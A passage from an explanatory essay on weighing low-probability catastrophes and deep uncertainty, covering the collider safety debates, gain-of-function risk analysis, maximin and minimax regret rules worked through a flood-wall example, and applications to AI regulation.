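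Nordhaus illustrates a practical test with officials deciding how far from an earthquake fault to allow building. They first plan for earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year, then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the best distance settles at 100 metres, they can ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the method has failed to identify a best distance. In the published version of this work, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that no universal rule determines when analysts should use cost-benefit analysis. The infinity in the dismal theorem comes from an unrealistic utility function, but an analyst who ignores very unlikely catastrophes without running a test like this may recommend the wrong policy.

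### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Suppose a scientific report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

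They suppose the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

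Assuming a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They divide possible flaws into failures of theory, model and calculation. In 1954, for example, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. Their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the test released the energy of 15 million tons. They made this mistake even though they understood the underlying theory and knew that an error could be dangerous.

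If a report puts a risk at 30 percent, a flaw in its argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. If the report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is almost no room for the figure to fall. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can rule out its own failure, but a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both fail. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the estimate would still rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

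The weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which hardly anyone knows how to estimate. If that probability were one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the total would remain at about one in a billion. A flawed proof that an experiment is safe does not make the experiment dangerous, so the analyst has to ask how likely the catastrophe seemed before anyone produced the proof. People who disagree about that will get very different totals from the same formula.

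### The collider debate

Physicists had to answer such questions in 1999 and 2000, before they started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Its collisions might in theory produce a "strangelet", a clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb ordinary atoms until it had converted the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Most experts thought this virtually impossible.

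Busza and other physicists examined the danger for Brookhaven in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They argued that a dangerous strangelet, though extremely unlikely anywhere, would have been more likely at earlier, less powerful accelerators. They also noted that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. A team at CERN, the European physics laboratory, made a similar argument from the rate at which stars explode, and concluded that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million.

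The CERN team described its limit on the probability of catastrophe as safe and stringent. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, such as by a radiation leak. For anyone averse to risk, a gamble that could kill everyone is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its expected deaths. The leader of the CERN team called the multiplication "absurd". But it is an ordinary expected-value calculation, and someone who rejects it for strangelets needs a reason to accept it for asteroids.

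Kent also compared the limit with British rules on nuclear waste, which did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing a handful of people. Applying the same standard to 6 billion people gives a yearly limit of about one in a million billion. Kent stressed that the CERN figure was an upper bound and that the true risk might well be zero. He complained that the physicists had treated the bound as reassuring by itself. In the first version of their review, Busza and colleagues had said that bounds as high as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected.

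The evidence from nature also had gaps. The argument from the Moon relied on collisions between iron nuclei, but the collider would use gold nuclei, which are more than three times as heavy. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes this difference, but adds that such weaknesses do not show that the collider was dangerous. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the CERN team's argument. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, far more than the risk it was meant to rule out.

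In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a serious flaw in the safety argument that reviewers had missed. People could only ever observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and found a risk of less than one in a trillion a year, so the conclusion still held.

The debate resumed over CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared could create dangerous black holes. Giddings and Mangano's 2008 safety study made three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should still be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced dangerous ones already. If that was also wrong, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that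 astronomers can still see. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. Ord and colleagues praised the study's structure but thought that no single report could justify so much confidence. Even if 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable and the study had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent for the risk to be acceptable.

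Both colliders have since run for years without incident. That does little to settle the argument, because they would almost certainly have done so even if the risk had been one in a million.

Posner tried to settle the matter with a full cost-benefit analysis of the Brookhaven collider. Counting a benefit of $250 million a year, its net present value before any catastrophe was $400 million. Posner put the cost of losing the Earth at $600 trillion, which is 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at only $50,000 each. Parson showed how easily the conclusion changes:

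| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Present value of the risk | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN team's bound) | $10 million | $390 million |
| 1 in 500 billion (lowest Brookhaven bound) | $10,000 | About $400 million |

At $5 million per life, the middle row would change from a gain of $390 million to a loss of $600 million. If the benefit were $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider would not be worth building even without the risk. Parson thought officials would decide on other grounds, weighing caution against the pursuit of knowledge, and use numbers like these to defend the decision afterwards.

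Kent's more practical suggestion was that the laboratory could have waited, paid for more research on strangelets and asked experts with no stake in the project to check the results. Posner compared only running the collider with closing it. A delay may be better than either of those options if it has few drawbacks and could greatly reduce the uncertainty.

### Putting a price on everyone's death

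Posner usually valued a life at a few million dollars, but cut the figure a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. He reasoned that studies of wages do not cover such small risks and that people tend to ignore them. He also argued that, since willingness to pay does not rise linearly with risk when risks are large, it might not do so when they are tiny. Parson rejected all three reasons. A lack of data is not evidence for a lower value, and people often overestimate small risks when they dread them. In standard theory, the value of a life varies when the risk is large but is constant for risks below about 1 in 1,000.

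Applying the usual price to everyone on Earth also produces a sum nobody could pay. At $10 million per death avoided, as in the town with the contaminated water, the lives of 8 billion people come to $80 quadrillion, more than 600 times what the world produces in a year. The price still makes sense for a small change in the risk. At that price, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $10 per person, or $80 billion in all, though people in poor countries could afford less. If the chance were 1 in 10, the payment would be $1 million per person, which hardly anyone has.

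The price may also fail to capture what extinction would destroy. Someone who pays for safer water expects that, even in the worst case, their family, friends and everything else they care about will survive. Extinction would destroy those too. Posner's doubling for future lives is a guess at one part of this extra loss.

The Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh took up the subject in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh argued that extinction is a different kind of loss from a war or depression, because nobody is left to recover. To show this, Leigh added a survival term, S, to the standard formula for social welfare:

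W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

The formula adds up the utility of consumption, u(c), over all future time, with later years discounted at the rate ρ. S is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. In a depression, consumption falls for some years and then recovers, whereas extinction removes every later year from the sum.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the discount rate, ρ. If welfare would otherwise stay constant, extinction today loses the equivalent of 1/ρ years of welfare. That is 20 years at a rate of 5 percent, 100 years at 1 percent and 1,000 years at 0.1 percent. Leigh points out that at 5 percent, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives in 500 years, which few people would accept. But Leigh thinks the deaths of everyone now alive would be enough to justify spending more, even without giving weight to people who are not yet born.

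Most of the lecture concerns why societies spend so little on survival. Future people cannot vote or pay. A country that makes its laboratories safer bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Firms profit from more powerful technology and earn much less from safeguards. Politicians get little credit for successful prevention because nothing happens. These are good reasons to expect too little spending, but to work out the right amount, an analyst still needs the probability of extinction and an estimate of how far each measure would reduce it. Leigh accepts that such probabilities are hard to specify, but says that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would leave governments without a disciplined way to think about the scale of the loss.

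### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a million people by magic unless a passer-by hands over $10. The passer-by is almost sure that this is a lie, but cannot put the probability that it is true at zero. The stranger can raise the number of victims until the expected loss is larger than $10. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. They call a way of making decisions fanatical if it lets any chance, however small, of a large enough gain or loss outweigh everything else. Maximising expected value is fanatical unless there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

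Some philosophers accept fanaticism because it is hard to reject. Most people would give up a programme that is certain to save 1,000 lives for one that is 99 percent as likely to succeed but would save ten times as many. If each new offer cuts the previous chance by 1 percent and multiplies the lives saved by ten, every step looks like an improvement. But after 2,300 steps, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 11 billion. A person who accepts every step, and whose preferences are consistent, must prefer this near-certain failure to saving 1,000 people for sure. To avoid that result, the person has to refuse some step that looks just like the others.

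Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff is one option, but it makes the decision depend on how people divide up the risk. If a government ignores anything below 1 in a billion, it could approve a million experiments that each have a 1-in-2-billion chance of ending the world. Together they would have about a 1-in-2,000 chance of doing so.

Another way is to cap utility, as Pindyck did. The passer-by can then keep the $10 if the threat is unlikely enough. But once a loss is close to the cap, making it far worse barely lowers utility, so a leader who had already put most of humanity at risk would have little reason to protect the rest.

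Ord and colleagues offer a more limited defence. Someone might worry that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. Since nobody knows how it could, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This argument answers many strange threats, including most of those a stranger on the street might make. It does not help with strangelets, because physicists could describe how running a collider might produce one, but not how leaving it switched off might.

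The method can also favour taking a small risk of catastrophe. According to a post about the Large Hadron Collider on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying humanity would be worth taking if the project otherwise made every life better by just over one part in a billion, or about two and a half seconds of an 80-year life. By the same arithmetic, the 120 expected deaths at Brookhaven would be worth accepting if everyone on Earth gained about 50 seconds of life. Many people would refuse to let 120 people die for that, which suggests that they do not simply add up benefits. Fischhoff's view that people accept options, not risks by themselves, also applies here, so Kent's comparison with 120 certain deaths counts only against a project whose benefits are not worth 120 lives.

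*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging is beside the point for AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A person doesn't have to be a fanatic to take a probability that high seriously. People can still dispute the figure, and one response is to use decision rules that don't require probabilities.

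### The analysis of gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research was the subject of a rare attempt at such an analysis for the government. In this research, scientists give a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. This research might help public health officials recognise dangerous strains and develop vaccines, but it could also start a pandemic if a modified pathogen escaped or someone released it deliberately.

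The US government stopped funding such studies on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014. Minutes of the NSABB (2016), its advisory board on biosecurity, show that the board's first task was to recommend how an independent team should assess the risks and benefits. The National Institutes of Health then hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to do the assessment, and also commissioned a separate ethical analysis.

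*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarised the eight-month study. Gryphon estimated the risk of accidents in numbers, assessed theft and deliberate misuse partly in numbers, and studied the benefits separately. For each kind of experiment, the analysts asked how much more dangerous the modified virus would be than the natural one. This baseline is sensible because laboratories would still work with natural viruses if they stopped modifying them. But it can make a modification look harmless simply because the natural virus is already dangerous.

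The firm lacked basic information about laboratory safety, so it could give only relative risks for accidents. It could say that one experiment was several times riskier than another, but not how likely either was to start a pandemic. It also did not combine the three parts into a single total. Officials could therefore use the study to decide which experiments needed the closest attention, but not whether an experiment's benefits were worth its risks. Researchers could have collected much of the missing information, probably at a small cost compared with the harm of a pandemic.

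Outsiders had little time to check Gryphon Scientific's report. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complained of having less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, and reviewed only the chapter on accidents.

The analysis still influenced policy. The NSABB drew on it in a May 2016 report advising the government how to evaluate proposed studies. The board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight, and recommended an additional review before the government funded research in that subset. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a similar review process in December 2017, and the government lifted the funding pause. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy.

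## What can be done when the probabilities are unknown?

The analysts who studied gain-of-function research could not say how likely a laboratory accident was to start a pandemic, so they could not calculate an expected value. Officials often have the same problem with a new technology. They can make a rough guess at the probabilities, or use a decision rule that needs only a range of probabilities or none at all.

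In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A gambler at a roulette table faces risk, because anyone can work out the probabilities. Under what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for giving them probabilities. John Maynard Keynes thought this was true of the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time.

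In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) describes a middle case, bounded uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies within some range. Sometimes the range is enough to make a decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

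Deep uncertainty is a broader idea than Knightian uncertainty. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, use the term when analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Two experts with precise but very different probabilities therefore leave a government in deep uncertainty, even though neither expert feels any Knightian uncertainty.

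### Should people always assign a probability?

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, and people can have beliefs about anything, so on this view unknown probabilities need no special rule. Someone who chooses to live below an old dam has in effect judged how likely it is to fail. The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty and thought we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

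The main argument for this view is that people who don't follow the rules of probability can contradict themselves. Suppose someone offers to sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the dam fails this century, and another for $60 that pays $100 if it does not. A buyer can take both for $90 and be certain of collecting $100. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general result, that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, holds that if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them.

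Sunstein replies that people can always produce a number, but that acting on it isn't necessarily wise. A political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but hardly anyone would base a decision on it. People can also avoid guaranteed losses without settling on one probability, by refusing to buy or sell a betting ticket unless the price is clearly in their favour.

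Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, challenged the axioms themselves with a thought experiment. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and people make two choices:

1. They can win $100 if the ball is red, or win $100 if it is black.
2. They can win $100 if it is red or yellow, or win $100 if it is black or yellow.

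Many people bet on red in the first case and on "black or yellow" in the second. The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite, so no set of probabilities fits both. Within each choice, both bets pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn, so these people also violate the sure-thing principle. They seem to prefer bets whose chances they know, here 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. Ellsberg argued that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people do not wish to follow Savage's axioms.

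Bayesians have a good answer for the urn. A player can toss a coin and bet on black if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then exactly one in three, however many balls are black, so this bet is as good as a bet on red. But this works only because the player can bet on either colour, whereas a town below an old dam can't choose to gain from a flood.

### Four rules applied to a flood wall

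Suppose a coastal town has to choose between three flood walls. The table gives the total cost of each wall, including flood damage, in three possible futures. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Wall | Mild | Middling | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 60 | 400 |
| Medium | 40 | 50 | 200 |
| High | 130 | 130 | 130 |

If the town's engineers assign probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to the three futures, the low wall has an expected cost of 37 (0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 400). The medium wall's expected cost is 49.5 and the high wall's is 130, so the low wall is the best choice by expected value.

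Maximin needs no probabilities. The town looks at the worst result for each option and chooses the option whose worst result is best. The worst costs are 400, 200 and 130, so the town should build the high wall.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one for the future that occurs. The regret is the difference between the two, and the town chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. In the severe future, for example, the high wall would be best, so the regret from building the medium wall is 200 − 130 = 70.

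| Wall | Regret if mild | Regret if middling | Regret if severe | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 10 | 270 | 270 |
| Medium | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| High | 120 | 80 | 0 | 120 |

The town should now build the medium wall. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two rules agree only in special cases.

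In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who have some idea of the probabilities but cannot settle on one set. They find each option's lowest expected value across all the probability distributions they consider plausible, then choose the option for which that value is highest. Suppose the engineers agree on 0.15 for the middling future but put the severe one anywhere between 0.05 and 0.20. The worst case for the low and medium walls is 0.20, which gives expected costs of 95.5 and 73.5. The high wall still costs 130, so the engineers would choose the medium wall under this rule.

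The low wall would be best if the upper limit were below about 0.10, and the high wall would be best if it were above about 0.55. Engineers who disagree about the exact limit can therefore still agree on which wall to build. The rule is the same as maximising expected value when only one distribution is plausible, and the same as maximin when every distribution is plausible. It also accounts for the choices in Ellsberg's urn. The chance of drawing a black ball could be zero, so people who judge each bet by its worst plausible chance prefer red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second.

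### Problems with rules that use no probabilities

Maximin can require a large extra cost in one future to save very little in another. If the high wall cost 199 in every future, the town would still have to build it, because the medium wall costs 200 in the severe future. The town would spend 159 more than on the medium wall if the future were mild, and save only 1 if it were severe. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maximin as often too conservative for climate policy.

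Minimax regret takes account of such differences, but adding a poor option can change the choice among the others, which is awkward for a method of setting acceptable risk. Suppose an insurer offers a contract that would bring the town's total cost to 200 in the mild and middling futures, but only 60 in the severe one because of a large payout. The contract's maximum regret is 190, so the town won't buy it. But the lowest possible cost in the severe future is now 60 instead of 130, which raises the medium wall's maximum regret to 140. The high wall's stays at 120, so under this rule the town should now build the high wall.

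In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied minimax regret to climate policy. They combined published estimates of economic growth, warming, climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions into 100 different models. They found the best path for reducing emissions in each model, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models. The path with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. When they instead gave every model equal probability and maximised expected welfare, the best path reached that point nearly 30 years later.

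The main reason is that emitting too much can be far worse than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much led to about four times the average regret of emitting the same amount too little, and about 15 times the maximum regret. The worst cases came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, an effect that experts dispute.

Fear of the worst case does not fully explain the 30-year difference. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the lowest average regret, which reached zero in 2050 too. With equal weights, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare if both calculations use the same units and list of policies. Some of the difference must therefore come from the units or the list. The equal-probability path was not one of the 100 candidates.

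### Robust decision making at the Port of Los Angeles

In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed decision and look for the conditions in which it would turn out badly before asking how likely those conditions are. Sriver and colleagues used this method to study whether the Port of Los Angeles should protect a container terminal against extreme sea-level rise at its next rebuild, which they assumed would be in 2020.

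High-voltage cables run beneath the terminal, 2.8 metres above average sea level. Protecting them during the rebuilding would add about 1 percent to its cost. If the port did nothing and flooding later became too frequent, it would have to rebuild early and lose the remaining value of the terminal. The analysts estimated the present value of that loss as:

Loss = cost of rebuilding × (L − τ) ÷ L × e^(−dτ)

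Here L is the number of years the terminal would otherwise last, τ is the number of years until flooding becomes intolerable, and d is the discount rate, which they set at 5 percent. If a terminal would otherwise last 80 years and flooding forces the port to replace it after 40, the loss is about 6.8 percent of the cost of rebuilding, so protection costing 1 percent would have been well worth it. If the flooding comes after 65 years, the loss is only about 0.7 percent.

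The analysts next separated the inputs they could describe with ordinary probabilities from those they could not. They had two centuries of data on the gradual rise of the sea. They treated five other inputs as deeply uncertain: how fast melting ice sheets might suddenly raise the sea, when this might start, how much storm surges might grow, how long the terminal would last and how much flooding the port would tolerate. For each of these they chose a wide range, such as 30 to 100 years for the terminal's life.

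They then created 500 combinations of the five inputs, spread across the ranges, and calculated whether protection would pay for itself in each. It did in 173 cases but not in the other 327. In a few cases, the savings were as much as 20 times the cost.

A computer search for what the successful cases had in common produced three conditions: melting ice causes sea level to rise rapidly within a few decades, the terminal lasts more than 50 years, and storm surges become noticeably larger. Of the 500 cases, 113 met all three conditions, and protection paid for itself in 109 of those. The other 64 successful cases did not meet all three.

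The analysts used the average savings inside and outside this scenario to calculate that protection would be worthwhile if the scenario had a probability of at least 7 percent. With this break-even value, people who disagree about ice sheets only have to agree on whether the scenario's probability is above or below 7 percent, not on a forecast.

Two sets of sea-level projections gave the ice condition probabilities of 14 and 16 percent, so the other two conditions would each need a probability of about 67 percent for the whole scenario to reach the 7 percent threshold. But the port's terminals had never lasted 50 years, and larger surges were at the high end of what the evidence supported. Sriver and colleagues concluded that the port could reasonably leave this terminal unprotected, although protection might be worthwhile at one of the four facilities they studied.

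An ordinary analysis, with a probability for almost every input, led to similar advice. Even for a terminal that lasted 100 years, the chance that protection would pay for itself was at most 16 percent. Robust decision making therefore did not lead to a better choice in this case, but it showed which assumptions someone would have to believe to disagree with the advice.

In info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, the analyst also examines how wrong the assumptions could be. The analyst starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, and prefers the option that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate and still achieve that result. Suppose the town estimates a 5 percent chance of the severe future, keeps the chance of the middling one at 15 percent, and wants an expected cost of no more than 100. The low wall meets this requirement until the chance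 of the severe future reaches about 21 percent, and the medium wall until it reaches about 37 percent. The high wall never meets it, so the medium wall is the most robust. If the town could accept an expected cost of 130, the high wall would be the most robust, because it would meet the requirement whatever the probability. Critics object that when people know very little, the best estimate may be so poor that it makes no sense to measure errors from it.

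### Does choosing scenarios replace choosing probabilities?

If the town's engineers had left the severe future out of the table, they would have chosen the low wall under minimax regret and the medium one under maximin. Leaving it out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If they had added an even worse future, the results might have changed again. Deciding which futures are plausible enough to include requires a judgement about probability, even if nobody writes down a number.

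A reader made this objection to *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. The author replied that the objection was justified, but that researchers have methods for discovering relevant scenarios and so don't have to pick them arbitrarily. In the port study, for example, a computer search found the combination of a long-lived terminal and rapidly melting ice, which nobody had chosen in advance. It searched 500 cases that Sriver and colleagues had spread across the ranges without claiming that they were equally likely.

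This answers only part of the objection. The analysts still had to choose the ranges, and they weighted the sampled cases equally when they calculated the 7 percent threshold. They acknowledged that the threshold would be higher if the cases with the largest savings were less likely than the rest. A higher threshold would strengthen their advice against protection, but in another study unequal weights might change the recommendation.

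Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, defends cost-benefit analysis differently. Analysts can run it under many views of both the facts and the values, and see which disagreements change the ranking of the options. People may then agree on an action without agreeing on the reasons for it. This works if some option does well under most of the views. If every option does badly under some view that people take seriously, they still have to decide how much weight to give those views.

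### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Decision-makers may be able to learn the probabilities by waiting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why waiting matters more when a decision is irreversible. Suppose a project would bring a region $30 million but destroy a wetland. The wetland is equally likely to be worth nothing or $50 million, and biologists need a year to find out which. Building now has an expected gain of $30 million − $25 million = $5 million, so it looks better than never building.

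The region can wait for the biologists' results and build only if the wetland turns out to be worthless. Suppose a year's delay reduces the project's value to $28 million. The expected gain from waiting is half that, or $14 million. Waiting without learning anything would be worth only $3 million, so the other $11 million comes from being able to use the biologists' results. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. If people could restore the wetland at no cost, the region should build at once and undo the damage if necessary, for an expected gain of $15 million.

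The French economist Claude Henry similarly concluded in the same year that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will take irreversible steps too often. According to *Metis AI* (2026), ordinary expected-value calculations undervalue the ability to change course because they treat a decision as a single event. This is true of calculations that compare only building now with never building, but an analyst who draws a decision tree with a branch for waiting will get the right answer using ordinary probabilities.

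The same reasoning can count against precaution. A town can't recover the cost of a high flood wall if the sea stays calm, but it may be able to make a medium wall taller later. Waiting can also allow permanent harm, such as the extinction of a species. Sunstein notes that the 2003 version of Circular A-4 invited agencies to consider deferring a decision while they collected data, but warned that delay has costs too. An agency that lacks the data to decide may also lack the data to judge whether it should wait.

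A small trial sometimes avoids this dilemma. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to adopt AI while the technology is improving quickly. A company that waits keeps its money but learns nothing about using AI in its own business, whereas a pilot lets it learn while postponing the main investment. For a technology that could cause irreversible harm, though, a pilot helps only if the trial itself is safe.

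### Maximin and the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle covers several different rules. The strictest forbids anyone to do anything that might endanger health or safety without first proving it safe. The European Union uses a milder version, which includes comparing the costs of regulating and of not regulating. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a version that relies on maximin.

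The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner illustrates it with two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, the second seems clearly better. Following John Rawls, Gardiner recommends maximin when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking the chance, and would find the worst outcome unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which requires a rough judgement of probability.

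Sunstein accepts part of this argument. Sunstein's earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but attractive in some conditions. The 2024 article considers a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it to avoid a fairly small loss. Sunstein argues that the rule makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, their possible gains are not very different, and choosing the safer one does not cost too much. People can often judge these things without knowing the probabilities. In such cases, Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable even if they sometimes prove excessive.

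Economists have objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Such a person would accept a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of an even worse one to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible one. Sunstein replies that this example includes probabilities, whereas the argument for maximin applies when they are unknown. The objection still applies if people know that a probability is small, even if they don't know exactly how small.

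A more serious difficulty is that precautions have risks of their own. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious dangers that are up to 90 percent likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything it has on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for dangers that are very likely. A ban can also cause harm directly, and restrictions on genetically modified crops, for example, may deprive very poor people of cheap food. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that overregulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because people burned other fuels instead.

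### Uses in AI policy

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs a maximin approach. Tokson, a law professor, argues that experts cannot calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely but have good reasons to take it seriously, and that governments should not wait for exact figures before they regulate. Waiting would be a mistake, but that is also true under expected value, which works with rough estimates. To support maximin in particular, Tokson would have to show that regulation has a better worst case than the alternatives.

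Winter and Bullock doubt that it does. If democracies restrict AI, authoritarian states may develop it anyway, and powerful AI might help to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If extinction is possible both with and without strict regulation, the two worst cases are equally bad, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either policy. To choose, people would need at least a rough comparison of how likely extinction is under each.

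Their alternative is for governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they hire experts, collect information and obtain the legal powers they might need later. They would support spending almost any amount of public money on this, using the expected-value argument that even a 5 percent chance of some good effect would justify the cost. Their plan gives governments more options, but it may not preserve the option of a world without very powerful AI, since companies could build it while governments prepare.

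*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making for emergencies. Governments would imagine a wide range of AI crises and list the capabilities they would need in each. They would prioritize capabilities useful in many scenarios and cheap protection against the most severe ones, and they would review the plan whenever they saw warning signs they had agreed on in advance.

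*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) uses a worst-case rule to study how fast a company should be allowed to expand a technology that may be dangerous. In their model, expansion is irreversible, and people learn about the technology by using it and as time passes. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from disaster than the rest of society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. A company with worrying private information may choose to stay below the cap, which can only help the regulator.

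The worst case in this model covers only what the company knows and wants. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous, because the cap depends on it.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a different unknown, the productivity of research on AI safety. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to limit the monthly chance of a catastrophe (a permanent loss of human control over AI) and to delay development by no more than a year. The promise has to hold for every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

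Without new safety research, the final model in Gan's main scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and a year's delay would extend it to 30 months. The two promises are therefore compatible only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30).

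One way to keep both promises is to do safety research first and then follow the original development schedule. Because its computing power keeps growing, the company can later keep to that schedule with a smaller share of its computers and use the rest for more safety research. This plan works if productivity is at least 21 percent above the minimum that any plan would need. At that level, a version of the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

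These figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Gan's regulator does not need a probability for each level of productivity, but does need evidence that productivity is above the minimum. Gan points out that nobody has yet measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger.

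## Who gains, who bears the risk, and how should each count?

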